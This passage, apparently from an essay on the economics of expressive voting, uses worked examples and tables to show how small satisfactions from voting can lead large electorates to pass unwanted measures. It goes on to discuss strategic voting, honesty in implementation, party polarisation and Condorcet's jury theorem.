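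Suppose three or more voters all vote yes. No single voter can change the outcome, so p is zero, and anyone who switched to no would give up her $5 and still pay the $100. Unanimous yes is therefore an equilibrium, though it leaves every voter $95 worse off than unanimous no would. Unanimous no is not an equilibrium, because any one voter could switch to yes and collect $5 without causing the measure to pass.

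This equilibrium survives the usual assumption that nobody casts a vote that can only hurt her, because a yes vote earns the voter $5 whenever it does not decide the outcome.

Hillman's two taxpayers can also end up with a transfer that neither wants. In a third equilibrium, each votes yes half the time, so the transfer goes ahead a quarter of the time. With many voters, according to Hillman, everyone votes yes and ends up worse off than if everyone had voted no. He calls such unwanted results "expressive-policy traps" in the published version of his paper.

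### When nobody is sure of the others

People rarely know that a vote will be unanimous. Suppose instead that each person votes yes with the same probability, q. With m = (n − 1)/2, a voter decides the result only if exactly m of the other n − 1 vote yes, so

p = C(n − 1, m) × (q(1 − q))^m

where C(n − 1, m) is the number of ways to pick m people out of n − 1. If q is somewhere between 0 and 1 in equilibrium, yes and no must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would pick the better one. That requires p to be exactly 0.05.

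For three voters the condition is 2q(1 − q) = 0.05, so q is either 0.026 or 0.974. The low value is stable. If people became slightly more likely to vote yes, p, the chance of a tie, would rise above 0.05, no would become the better vote, and q would fall back. The high value is a tipping point, because the same small increase there makes a tie less likely and yes more attractive, so q keeps rising until everyone votes yes. A committee of three falls into the trap only if each member is more than 97% sure that each of the others will vote yes.

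The next table gives the stable value of q for groups of different sizes. The last column includes the satisfaction of voting yes.

| Voters | Chance that each votes yes | Chance that the measure passes | Average result per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.2% | −$0.07 |
| 11 | 24% | 3% | −$2 |
| 51 | 41% | 10% | −$8 |
| 101 | 45% | 17% | −$14 |
| 201 | 48% | 31% | −$29 |
| 255 | 49.9% | 49% | −$47 |
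| 257 or more | 100% | 100% | −$95 |

In a larger group, a tie is less likely at any given q, so q has to move closer to one half to keep p at 0.05. The largest possible p, reached when q is one half, is just above 0.05 with 255 voters and just below it with 257. With 257 or more voters, yes is therefore the better vote whatever the common q, and unanimous yes is the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike.

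Much smaller groups can also fall into the trap. With 101 voters, the tipping point is 55%, so the group ends up unanimous if each member expects the others to vote yes with a probability of, say, 60%.

The size at which the stable low value of q disappears is roughly

n = 0.64 × (x/d)²

for a voter with no outcome-based moral payoff, and x − δ takes the place of x for one who has it. The ratio is squared because p in an even race falls only with the square root of n. In Lomasky's referendum, with $1 of satisfaction against a $100 tax, the threshold is about 6,400 voters. For people like Ana, who would be $60 worse off with the shelter and get 50 cents from a yes, it is about 9,200. Her town has 10,001 voters, so if they were all like her they would build the shelter unanimously. If the satisfaction were worth only one cent against $100, the threshold would be around 64 million.

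All of this holds even if nobody votes at random. Suppose people's satisfaction varies evenly from nothing to $10, and each person votes yes if hers exceeds $100 × p. Then q is the share of people whose satisfaction exceeds that amount. The low value of q is 5% for three voters and 46% for 101, and it again disappears at 257.

The damage comes from the effect of each yes vote on the other voters. In the 101-person equilibrium, a yes vote gives the voter $5 and costs her $5 in expectation. It also costs the other 100 people a total of $500, which she does not take into account.

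### Losing by one vote

In one more equilibrium where everyone's vote is fixed, the measure fails by exactly one vote, which is by far the best of these outcomes for the voters. With 101 people, 50 vote yes and 51 vote no. A yes voter who switched would lose her $5. A no voter who switched would gain $5 but pass the measure, which would cost her $100. The same pattern is an equilibrium in a group of any size, including electorates far above the threshold in the table.

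It is hard to believe in, though. Fifty-one people have to accept nothing while 50 others, identical to them, collect $5 each. Everyone has to know which group she belongs to, and there are about 2 × 10^29 ways to divide 101 people like this. A small amount of doubt also undoes it. If each of the others has even a 1 in 900 chance of marking the wrong box, a yes voter's chance of accidentally passing the measure exceeds 5%, and she does better to switch to no. (There are also in-between patterns, where some people always vote no and the rest leave their votes to chance. These too require people to know their parts.)

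A roll call would coordinate the voters. If people vote one at a time and in the open, the first 50 can safely vote yes because they foresee that the last 51 will block the measure. Hillman notes that his two taxpayers would do the same if they voted in turn, with the first voting generously and the second using the veto. In theory, the result holds for any number of voters, but no national electorate could vote this way. The result also assumes that everyone reasons correctly to the end of the list and that those who vote no don't mind looking mean in public.

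### Which predictions fail, and why

This result violates the Pareto principle, because a large enough group passes the measure even though every voter would rather it failed. That remains true after counting the satisfaction of voting yes, since each voter would still be $95 better off if all had voted no. The result also contradicts the prediction that people vote for the option they prefer, and the idea that group size is irrelevant when preferences are the same. A group of three of these voters almost never passes the measure, while a group of 257 passes it every time.

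Feddersen and colleagues stated in their 2006 draft that all voters may prefer B and still elect A, where "prefer" refers to what a person would choose if made dictator. They explained that their experiment fixed p, the probability that a vote is decisive, by drawing a ballot at random because voting games tend to have several equilibria, so the experimenter cannot learn what voters believe about p by making the electorate larger. In the game with 101 voters, for example, p is 0.05 in the stable even equilibrium, zero under unanimity, and either zero or one, depending on the voter, when the measure loses by one vote.

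This result, like moral bias, requires that the $5 not shrink in proportion to p. It also requires that a majority feel the satisfaction, unless small voting costs keep the selfish voters at home.

Finally, the voters cannot make binding agreements with one another. If they could all commit to voting yes with a probability of one third, each of the 101 would gain about $1.60 on average and the measure would almost never pass. The voters know what the measure costs, know that the others dislike it too, and calculate p correctly, so ignorance does not explain the result.

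### Larger committees and stricter rules

Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2020), in *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*, model a committee voting on a proposal that some may consider ethical. Members who vote for it get expressive utility, but all members pay a cost if it passes. The model predicts a larger share of yes votes in larger committees and under stricter voting rules, because each member is then less likely to decide the result. Their laboratory experiment supports these predictions.

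The simple game gives a similar result. In the stable equilibrium with 101 voters, each voter has a 45% chance of voting yes under simple majority, 62% if the measure needs two thirds, and 97% if it needs unanimity. People vote yes more readily when the threshold is higher because they count on it to stop the measure.

With 101 voters, the measure passes 17% of the time under simple majority and 16% under the two-thirds rule, so the extra yes votes under the stricter rule almost exactly offset the higher bar. Under unanimity it passes just under 5% of the time, and never more than 5% however large the group. This is because a voter decides the result only if all the others say yes, which happens 5% of the time when she is indifferent. The measure then passes only if she says yes too. In a committee of three, however, the unwanted measure is more likely to pass under unanimity (1.1%) than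 under simple majority (0.2%).

In an old argument about constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock belong to a tradition in which requiring unanimous consent removes the problems of majority rule. Brennan and Lomasky (1993), in *Consensus, efficiency, and contractarian justification*, reply that the voter's dilemma is a feature of all collective decisions, including unanimous ones. The game supports their point about what votes reveal, since 97% of ballots favor something that no voter wants. It gives less support to the idea that unanimity offers no protection, because everyone voting yes is no longer an equilibrium when each voter would know that her ballot alone could block the proposal.

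The protection depends on people thinking carefully about one another. If each member assumes somebody else will block the measure, they all vote yes and it passes. Ginzburg and colleagues allow for this by using a level-k model, which gives committee members different depths of reasoning. In most such models, a level-1 person assumes everyone else votes at random and chooses her best vote on that basis. A level-2 person assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

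In a committee of seven with the $100 and $5 payoffs and simple majority rule, a level-1 member thinks she has a 31% chance of deciding the outcome, so she votes no. A level-2 member expects six no votes, concludes that hers can't matter, and votes yes. A level-3 member expects six yes votes and also votes yes. The measure therefore passes if at least four of the seven members are at level 2 or higher. In a committee of 257 or more, even level-1 members vote yes, so size has the effect that Ginzburg and colleagues predict.

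The same seven people vote differently under unanimity. A level-1 member now thinks she has only a 1 in 64 chance of deciding the outcome, so she votes yes. A level-2 member expects everyone else to vote yes, which would make her vote decisive, so she votes no. The stricter rule therefore raises the number of yes votes only if the committee has more level-1 than level-2 members. Reversals like this may be why the journal version, *Counting on my vote not counting* (2022), limits its predictions to cases that meet "certain sufficient conditions".

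### Are the voters making a mistake?

The measure leaves the voters worse off, even if their $5 of satisfaction counts as much as any other pleasure, because each of them pays $100. But the money is meant to help homeless people. With 257 voters, the measure raises $25,700, and the voters lose $24,415 after allowing for their satisfaction. If the people it helps gain more than $24,415, there is a net gain overall. The programme could waste nearly 5% of the money and still produce a net gain in dollars, and it could waste a good deal more if a dollar matters more to a homeless person than to a taxpayer.

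By the Pareto principle, the measure is worse than the alternative only if the voters are the only people who count. If outsiders count too, somebody prefers the measure, and the principle doesn't rank the two. In Feddersen and colleagues' set-up, for example, moral bias makes the group as a whole richer. Tyran and Wagner likewise allow that expressive voting can help or harm. Voters may burden themselves by passing measures they don't want, or they may support the arts, the environment or people in need when self-interest alone would not have led them to.

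In the game, the $5 does not depend on how much good the measure does. The 257 voters pass it whether outsiders gain a million dollars or nothing, as long as voting yes feels equally good. Hillman gives foreign aid as an example. He argues that aid has not helped the poor in low-income countries, because political elites take it, and that it continues because giving it satisfies the donors. (Economists dispute the first claim.) He also describes a traveller in a poor country who meets a girl selling trinkets during school hours. A companion explains that buying them will encourage her parents to keep her out of school. The traveller puts the trinkets back but later secretly buys some.

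Another way to defend the voters is to question whether the choice a person would make alone should count as her real preference. When she decides alone, her own $100 is at stake and may crowd out her judgement of what is right. In a large electorate her own stake almost disappears, which Brennan and Lomasky call the "veil of insignificance". Perhaps that is a good position from which to judge a moral question. But a person whose vote is very unlikely to affect what she pays has little reason to ask whether the shelter is worth $100 a head, or whether a cheaper one would do. The defence is therefore more convincing for a question of principle than for a budget.

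Whether total welfare rises depends on facts outside the voting model, mainly how well people's idea of generosity matches what actually helps. If the match is poor, or if voters' satisfaction comes from spite, a large electorate can harm both itself and others.

### Ways out of the trap

One remedy is to let fewer people decide, since a committee of three almost never passes the measure. Unanimous yes is still an equilibrium with three voters, though an unlikely one, and only a single decision-maker rules it out. A small committee would also reject measures that do outsiders more good than they cost, for the same reason it rejects wasteful ones. And if three people decide for a town of 10,001, their interests need to resemble everyone else's.

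Under a random-dictator vote, each voter's chance of being decisive, p, is 1/n however the others vote. With up to 19 voters, p is above 0.05 and everybody votes no, so the trap disappears. With 21 or more, p is below 0.05 and everybody votes yes. Between 21 and 255 voters, this is worse than the stable equilibrium under simple majority, because 1/n falls faster than the chance of a tie in an even race. For 101 voters, the random draw raises the chance that the measure passes from 17% to 100%.

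Drawing the name before the vote works much better. One resident, chosen at random, learns that the decision is hers and says no. But she alone is then responsible, which may push her towards the ethical option after all. Tyran and Wagner also object that the random-dictator procedure does not feel like voting, and most citizens would probably agree. And when people disagree, a measure with 10% support has a 10% chance of becoming law.

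Printing each voter's cost on the ballot is cheap and would help people who don't know what a measure will cost them. The voters in the game already know, so they would learn nothing from it. It might still make voting yes less satisfying, but the effect would be modest. If it halved the satisfaction to $2.50, the electorate size at which passage becomes certain would rise from 257 voters to 1,021. That could help a village, but the measure would still be certain to pass in a city. Printing the cost could also backfire. If a bigger sacrifice makes voting yes feel more generous, so that the satisfaction stays at 5% of the cost, the measure would lose no votes even if the tax rose from $100 to $1,000.

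Hillman thinks that economists' usual remedies for people imposing costs on one another don't apply here. Governments can't tax or regulate expressive people as they can a polluter. In the game, a $5 fee for voting yes would be enough, but collecting it would mean ending the secret ballot. Private bargaining wouldn't work either, because paying one person to vote no changes nothing if 256 others vote yes. The remaining option is to point out to people that they are voting expressively, but Hillman doubts that they would welcome this or stop.

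Hillman's other, less respectable suggestion is that politicians can learn to campaign on generous policies and, once elected, carry out only as much of them as voters really want. Voters get the satisfaction of supporting generosity and keep most of their money, while a party that fully carried out its promises would lose the next election. By Hillman's own account, this encourages still more grand talk, because talk now replaces the policy. It also leaves the people the policies were meant to help with very little.

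## Ballots, preferences and strategy with more options or competing parties

Ana's town has so far voted yes or no on a single measure. With a third option, majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when voters have no moral motives, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once: accept whatever rankings people have, obey the Pareto principle, order each pair of options by looking only at how people order that pair, and avoid simply copying one person's ranking.

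Arrow's theorem still holds when voters have moral payoffs, because its proof applies to any rankings, whatever their source. But Arrow's conditions are attractive mainly for rankings of outcomes. Casting a ballot is an act, and an expressive voter may rank the possible votes differently from the outcomes.

Suppose the town can build the shelter, hand out hotel vouchers or do nothing. Ana, Ben and Cara are each typical of a third of its voters. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them after tax and how much satisfaction they get from backing it. Both values are zero for doing nothing.

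| Voter | Shelter: outcome | Shelter: backing it | Vouchers: outcome | Vouchers: backing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −$60 | 50¢ | −$10 | 20¢ |
| Ben | −$80 | 40¢ | −$20 | 10¢ |
| Cara | −$30 | 20¢ | $5 | 60¢ |

Judged by outcomes alone, majorities prefer doing nothing to vouchers, and vouchers to the shelter. But if p is one in a million, the outcomes are worth less than a hundredth of a cent in anyone's decision, so people vote for whichever option gives them more satisfaction to support. Majorities then rank the options in reverse, with the shelter above vouchers and vouchers above doing nothing. This ranking satisfies the Pareto principle with respect to the ballots, since all three voters rank the shelter above doing nothing on their ballots, but it violates the principle with respect to outcomes, since all three would rather do nothing than build the shelter.

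Arrow's framework also assumes that a person's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the ballot. But vouchers may seem generous compared with doing nothing and stingy compared with a shelter. *Expressive Politics* (Howell, Krasa and Polborn, 2025) describes a model by Callander and Wilson in which preferences do depend on the other options. In that model, a third candidate who opposes immigration can make voters care more about how the two main candidates differ on the issue.

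### Which ranking should count?

Goodin and Roberts put both rankings inside one person. Wikisum's *Goodin and Roberts*, a set of student notes on their article, reports the argument in more detail than its published extract does. Everyone has selfish and ethical preferences, and, as in the low-cost theory, a larger electorate makes it easier to vote by the ethical ones. The voter "sighs while choosing the ethical course of action", but she chooses it. Goodin and Roberts concluded that parties would gain more from a moral crusade than from arguing about who gets what. They also thought that election results reveal mainly ethical preferences, provided the parties have framed the debate in those terms. (A footnote in *The Ethical Voter* quotes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who believed the opposite: that groups are more selfish than their members are in personal dealings.)

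The anonymous note-taker at Wikisum objects that ethical voters also want particular policies, on abortion or school prayer for example, and that if one vote can't advance a voter's selfish aims, it can't advance her ethical ones either. The objection is right about the outcome-based moral payoff, δ, but not about the satisfaction of the act itself, d, which Goodin and Roberts need for their conclusion.

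If elections should register ethical preferences, the outcome in the table is not a failure. Brennan and Lomasky defended a version of this view. As Hamlin and Jennings explain it, Brennan and Lomasky compare both voting and shopping with the choice a person would make after full reflection. Shoppers may buy too little of merit goods, which are things they would value more on reflection. Their votes may come closer to the reflective choice, and thinking about how to vote may even change what they buy afterwards.

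But ballots can be distorted too. Hamlin and Jennings describe George Akerlof's work on illusion, which suggests that people who benefit from a bad arrangement persuade themselves it is fine and then sincerely vote to keep it. Timur Kuran's work on communist Eastern Europe concerns public support given under pressure, which can collapse quickly, as it did in 1989. Hamlin and Jennings propose stability as a rough test, because sincere views should last longer. This test would not identify Akerlof's voters, whose self-deception may be very stable. Counting voters' rankings of outcomes instead would be difficult in practice, because a large election doesn't collect them.

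### Voting for a favourite who can't win

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, concerns voting rules that always pick a single winner from voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, then in some situations a voter can get a better result by misreporting her ranking.

Suppose a voter prefers candidate A to B and B to C, and A has no chance of winning. B's victory over C would be worth $1,000 to her, and her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding between them, so voting for B instead of A has an expected value of one cent. If backing A gives her 50 cents' more satisfaction than backing B, she stays with A, and would switch only if the chance of her vote being decisive were above 1 in 2,000. The theorem still holds, since she could in principle get a better result by misreporting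 her preferences, but the expected gain is too small to make up for the satisfaction she would lose.

An altruist might desert A to help B win. If a million other people would each gain $1,000 from B's victory and she gives their gains a weight of 0.001, deserting A is worth about $10 to her.

The word "sincere" is ambiguous when applied to Ben's ballot. He enjoys backing the shelter but doesn't want the town to build it. When he puts it first, he isn't voting tactically, but his ballot still doesn't match his ranking of outcomes.

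Bernhardt, Krasa and Squintani (2023) argue in *Political Competition and Strategic Voting in Multi-Candidate Elections* against the usual theory of tactical voting, in which individuals weigh their own chance of being decisive. In a large electorate, any expressive payoff, however small, outweighs that chance, yet many people do vote tactically. Bernhardt and colleagues cite survey research that put the proportion at almost 40% in some constituencies at the 2010 British general election. In the same research, 1.4% of voters with the least incentive to vote tactically intended to back their second choice, compared with 27.1% of those with the most.

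Hamlin and Jennings report two replies by Geoffrey Brennan to this sort of evidence. Voters may think it frivolous to support a candidate who can't win, or they may get more satisfaction from booing C, by voting for B, than from cheering for A. Booing could explain the gap between 1.4% and 27.1% only if it is more satisfying when C might win. That is plausible, but the expressive payoff would then depend on C's chance of winning, and the theory would lose much of what made it distinctive.

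### One slightly honest person

A dislike of lying is another payoff from an act itself. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2011) studied how a very weak dislike of lying would affect a harder problem than running an election. A planner wants to choose an outcome by a rule that depends on everybody's preferences, which the participants know but she doesn't. She must design a game whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the rule permits.

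The economist Eric Maskin showed that, if people care only about outcomes, a procedure can have exactly the equilibrium outcomes that a rule approves only if the rule is monotonic. This means that if the rule approves A but stops approving it when people's preferences change, someone who previously ranked A at least as high as some other option must now rank that option above A.

Ordinary plurality voting fails this seemingly harmless condition. Suppose three members of a committee of seven rank A first, two rank B first, and two rank C first, B second and A last. A wins with three first places. If C's two supporters then move B to the top and keep A last, B wins by four to three, although nobody ranks A any lower than before.

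In the new situation, everyone could keep reporting the old preferences, and A would win. To prevent this, the planner would have to reward someone for exposing the lie. The reward would have to be an outcome that she prefers to A now but didn't in the old situation, or she would have claimed it then too. No such outcome exists.

Dutta and Sen add one participant who reports the truth unless lying would get her a better outcome. If there are at least three participants and at least one is like this, the planner can implement every rule that satisfies a much weaker condition called no veto power, which requires the rule to approve any option that is the favourite of all but one of the participants. Plurality voting satisfies this condition.

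In the game that does this, each participant announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If all of them, or all but one, announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and the rule approves that outcome for those preferences, that outcome is selected. Otherwise, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome.

If everyone tells the truth, nobody can change the outcome alone, so nobody gains by lying. If everyone tells the same lie, the honest person switches to the truth because doing so does not change the outcome, so the lie is not an equilibrium. In any other pattern, everyone, except perhaps one participant, could choose the outcome by naming a huge number. They will refrain only if they are already getting their favourite outcome, which the rule then approves under the no-veto-power condition.

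This taste for honesty is weaker than any d in the voting models, as the honest person wouldn't give up a cent for it. It works for the same reason as expressive voting in a large electorate, which is that when nobody can change the outcome alone, even a tiny motive settles what people do. The planner doesn't need to know who the honest person is. Dutta and Sen prove a similar result for a case where one particular person is honest only with some small probability.

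The result is still far from a usable procedure. Participants have to know one another's preferences, which is unrealistic in any group much larger than a committee. Disputes are also settled in favour of whoever names the highest number, a method no real committee uses. Dutta and Sen show that the numbers are unnecessary if everyone is slightly honest and preferences have a convenient structure, as they do in simple models of trade. With only two participants, some rules cannot be implemented even if both are honest.

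The honest person must also care about the facts being misreported. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Treading a fine line*, study people who feel bound to tell the truth only about certain participants' rankings of certain outcomes. In the committee of seven, the lie concerns the two people who used to support C. If the only honest member supports A and minds only misreporting her own ranking, she has no reason to expose the lie.

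### Deserting a favourite to stop an extremist

A group may sometimes do better if its members don't vote for their favourites. Li and Pique (2020), in *A theory of strategic voting with non-instrumental motives*, consider two centrist candidates and an extremist. All of the extremist's supporters vote. Each centrist voter enjoys backing the nearer centrist but would be happy with either winning. An unknown fraction of centrist voters are ethical and follow whatever rule is best for centrists as a group, much like Feddersen and Sandroni's voters.

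If all centrists vote for their favourites, they split evenly, and the extremist wins with more than a third of the electorate. To prevent this, the rule can require some ethical supporters of the centre-left candidate to vote for the centre-right one, starting with those who have the weakest preference between the two.

Let w be the value to each centrist of a centrist victory, θ the greatest satisfaction anyone can get from backing a candidate, and k the number of extremist voters divided by the number of centrists. Li and Pique place centrists evenly on a line from 0 to 1, with the boundary between the two candidates at one half. The rule asks ethical centre-left voters to switch if they are within a distance s of that boundary, where

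s³ = (w/θ) × (k − ½)

and s can't exceed one half, at which point they all switch. If w and θ are equal, the rule works out like this:

| Extremist's share of all voters | Ethical centre-left voters who switch | Chance that a centrist wins |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 49% | 94% |
| 36% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 100% | 67% |
| 45% | 100% | 36% |
| 48% | 100% | 15% |
| 49% | none | 0% |

In the last row, switching would still give the centre an 8% chance of winning, but that is worth less to the switchers than the satisfaction they would give up. They therefore go back to voting for their favourite, and the extremist wins for certain.

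How much this retreat matters depends on the stakes. If all ethical centre-left voters are already switching, they stop when k exceeds 1 − θ/(16w). If a centrist victory is worth ten times as much as the greatest expressive satisfaction, they stop only when the extremist has about 49.8% of the vote. In an extension where the extremist's turnout is uncertain, the retreat disappears once w is at least twice θ. The prediction in the early part of the table, that a stronger extremist brings more switching, is therefore more robust than the retreat. Li and Pique cite mixed evidence on tactical voting. A study of English constituencies found more of it where the margin of victory was larger, and one of the 1988 Canadian election found more in closer races.

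Laurent Bouton and Benjamin Ogden study ethical voters in *Group-Based Voting in Multicandidate Elections* (2017). The abstract of an earlier version, *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, describes two kinds of equilibrium. In one, everyone votes for their favourite candidate. In the other, two candidates receive all the votes. The same election can never have both kinds. Voters have more reason to back their favourite in a majority runoff than in a single-round election.

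In Bernhardt and colleagues' model, voters form their own groups. A group may agree to desert its favourite for a second choice if every member expects to be better off than if they had all voted expressively, and members would feel guilty about free riding. If the centrist candidate already leads, nobody needs to desert and she wins. If a candidate on one side leads narrowly, the other candidates' supporters may combine against her. When each side could form a large enough group to beat the other, neither can settle on a fixed plan, and the result is unpredictable even though everybody knows each candidate's support.

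In an extension of the model, two main candidates choose their platforms while a third, the spoiler, stands on the far right with no hope of winning. Moving towards the spoiler can help the centre-right candidate, because it makes her a more acceptable second choice for the spoiler's supporters and gives them more reason to keep the centre-left candidate out. If voters care little about expressing their views through their vote, the spoiler's entry changes nothing, because even her own supporters desert her. If they care somewhat more, both main candidates move towards her. Her entry makes the centre-right candidate less likely to win, but the spoiler still gains because the main candidates' platforms are now closer to her own. If voters care a great deal about expression, she takes too many votes from the centre-right and ends up worse off for having stood. Ralph Nader, who ran to the left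 of Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election, later said that he had hoped to push the Democrats in a more progressive direction.

### Do expressive voters pull parties together or push them apart?

Theorists disagree about how moral motives affect party competition, mostly because they make different assumptions about what voters enjoy expressing and whether they can stay at home. The usual starting point is a model in which voters and two parties are placed on a line from left to right, and everybody votes for the nearer party. If the parties want only to win, both settle at the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side.

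In Brennan and Hamlin's model, as Hamlin and Jennings describe it, people instead vote only for a party close enough to their own view to be worth supporting. Parties still move towards each other, but towards the most common position among voters (the mode) rather than the median.

For example, suppose 100 people are on a scale from 1 to 10, with 4 at position 1, 12 at 2, 20 at 3, 10 at 4, and 9 at each position from 5 to 10. The median voter is at 5. One party is at 3 and the other at 5, and voters at 4 who vote split evenly between them. If everyone votes for the nearer party, the party at 5 wins by 59 votes to 41. If people support only a party within one step of their own position, the party at 3 wins by 37 to 23, and the other 40 people stay at home.

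In Brennan and Hamlin's model, extremists abstain because no party represents their views, and moderates vote. If voters cared only about results, moderates would have the least reason to vote, because they are nearly indifferent between the parties. The model also makes endless majority cycles implausible, since voters would never support a platform too far from their views.

Greene and Nelson tested the turnout prediction and found extremists as likely to vote as moderates. Jennings and Drinkwater (2007), in *Who are the expressive voters?*, replied that a proper test has to look at motives as well as turnout. They found some evidence that extremists who don't vote are less likely to be instrumentally motivated, but call this only "some support" for the theory. Another study that Hamlin and Jennings cite looked at American primaries. Primaries open only to party members produce candidates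 who are further apart, which should raise turnout at the general election if voters care about results. Turnout was higher where the primaries were more open, as the expressive theory predicts.

Alexander Schuessler's theory reaches the opposite conclusion. As Hamlin and Jennings describe it, a vote identifies the voter with the other people who vote the same way, so parties resemble clubs competing for members. Attacking a rival party makes that party less attractive to join. If every party does this, the least committed voters stay at home, the remaining voters are more partisan, and the parties move apart. In both theories people abstain for expressive reasons, but the theories differ over whether the abstainers come from the edges or the middle of the political spectrum.

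In the 2025 model by Howell and colleagues, nobody abstains. Voters belong to one of two groups. They dislike voting for a position other than their own, and they enjoy voting for one that would upset the other group. A voter at position v who backs a candidate at position y gets

h|y − m| − g|y − v|

where m is the position of the typical member of the other group, h measures hostility, and g measures the discomfort of backing a view that isn't one's own. Candidates care about policy, so they weigh a position they like against their chance of winning. When the two groups are the same size and their typical members are more moderate than the candidates would like to be, the gap between the platforms is

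1 / (f × (1 − h/g))

Here h is the average hostility of the two groups, and f is larger when the candidates can predict the electorate's centre more confidently. With no hostility the gap is 1/f, the same as without any expressive payoff. If h is half of g, the gap doubles. As hostility rises further, the gap can keep growing until each candidate takes their own ideal position.

Hostility has this effect because it makes moderation less rewarding. A candidate who moves to the centre becomes more acceptable to some voters in the other group, but she also upsets that group less, so she loses some of her appeal among her own supporters. A larger g pulls the candidates back together. Voters with strong convictions therefore make the parties more moderate in this model, even though they hate to compromise. Howell and colleagues suggest that g falls when winners rarely carry out their promises,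 because people mind backing a policy they dislike less if it is unlikely to happen. If so, legislative gridlock would push the parties further apart.

One-sided hostility can instead bring the platforms closer together. Suppose each group sees the other as more extreme than that group's candidate really is, and the right is much more hostile than the left. The right's candidate then takes her own ideal position. The left's candidate moves towards her to avoid provoking the right and wins more than half the time, but left-wing voters lose most of their representation.

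Candidates may also choose how much anger to stir up. If everybody hears the same speeches, raising hostility equally on both sides gains neither candidate anything. If each candidate can reach her own side separately, each has a reason to stoke that side's anger, although both would be better off if neither did.

Expressive voting alone doesn't cause polarisation in this model, since voters who only want to back their own views produce the standard result. In Brennan and Hamlin's model, wanting to back a congenial party is enough to move the platforms, because people without such a party don't vote. A test to distinguish the two accounts has to measure what voters enjoy about their vote as well as who turns out.

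Boadway and Sato (2009), in *Ethical Voting and Political Competition*, give voters moral preferences in place of loyalties or hatreds, and find that both moral and selfish politics can persist. Their voters share an idea of the best policy, which trades equality against lower taxes, but they consider it only when a party's platform comes reasonably close to it. Otherwise, they judge that party purely by what it does for them. A party that faces few ethical voters has little reason to cater to them, so they stay few, while a party that does cater to them creates more. One party may even end up appealing to voters' morals and the other to their material interests. Goodin and Roberts expected moral crusades to benefit parties, but in this model that can depend on where a party starts. If the parties announce their platforms in turn, politics can also cycle between moral and selfish phases,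 a kind of instability that Brennan and Hamlin's argument doesn't rule out.

Expressive voters may also be easier to mislead. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova 2025) assumes that voters care about the policy they vote for, whether or not it wins. A challenger's true policy is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the current policy is 0, which is also what the median voter wants. Left-wing voters would like −0.2 and right-wing voters 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups. He can be vague but can't lie. If everyone sees the same advertisements, he always loses, because anything that attracts one group repels the other. But he can win if he tells left-wing voters only whether his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters only whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Hearing that it is in the range is just good enough to win over each group, so he wins whenever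 his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time.

A right-wing voter who considered when her vote could matter would not be misled this way. Her vote matters only if the left-wing voters also vote yes, and they do so only when the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, a range that is worse for her on average than the status quo. Titova proposes making all political advertisements public, so that voters have the same information and don't need to work out what the others have been told.

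## Why larger juries may decide worse

Titova's right-wing voter makes a mistake because she doesn't ask what the other voters must know for her vote to matter. The same question arises in juries and expert committees, whose members agree on the goal but have different information about how to reach it. Suppose Ana's town has built its shelter, and a panel must now decide whether residents have to stay sober. Every member wants the policy that gets more people into permanent homes, and each has seen some evidence, but nobody knows which policy that is.

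### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how well a majority can use such scattered evidence. Suppose the two policies are equally likely to be the better one, each member's evidence points to the better one with probability r, independently of the others, and everyone votes as her own evidence suggests. By his jury theorem, if r is above one half, a majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. With r at 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

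Adding two members to an odd-numbered panel changes the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new members side with the minority. When each member has a 60% chance (r) of voting correctly, the new members correct an error three times for every two times they create one, so the larger panel decides better.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) traces the near-certainty in Condorcet's jury theorem that a very large group decides correctly to the law of large numbers, which mathematicians knew before Condorcet. It credits him with proving that the probability of a correct decision rises steadily as the group grows. He used this result to argue that more people should take part in decisions.

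The argument for larger juries depends on members having roughly equal ability. If one member is right 90% of the time and two newcomers are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar result by Karotkin and Paroush, who concluded that a committee may have a best size, beyond which extra members make its decisions worse.

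### Jurors who think about ties

Condorcet assumed that people vote on their own evidence. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that rational jurors who care only about the verdict may not do so. A juror's vote matters only when the others are tied, and that tie can itself be evidence. In *Committee decisions*, Laslier and Weibull (2006) work out when that evidence outweighs the juror's own.

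Suppose a jury of nine decides by simple majority whether a defendant is guilty. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the two mistakes are equally bad. Each juror sees evidence of innocence with 80% probability if the defendant is innocent, and evidence of guilt with 70% probability if he is guilty. Now consider a juror who has seen evidence of innocence. If the other eight vote according to their evidence, her vote matters only when they split 4–4. That tie is about 3.0 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, while her own evidence is only 2.7 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. She should therefore vote guilty. In a jury of seven, she would still follow her evidence. If the two kinds of evidence were equally reliable, a tie would not be evidence either way.

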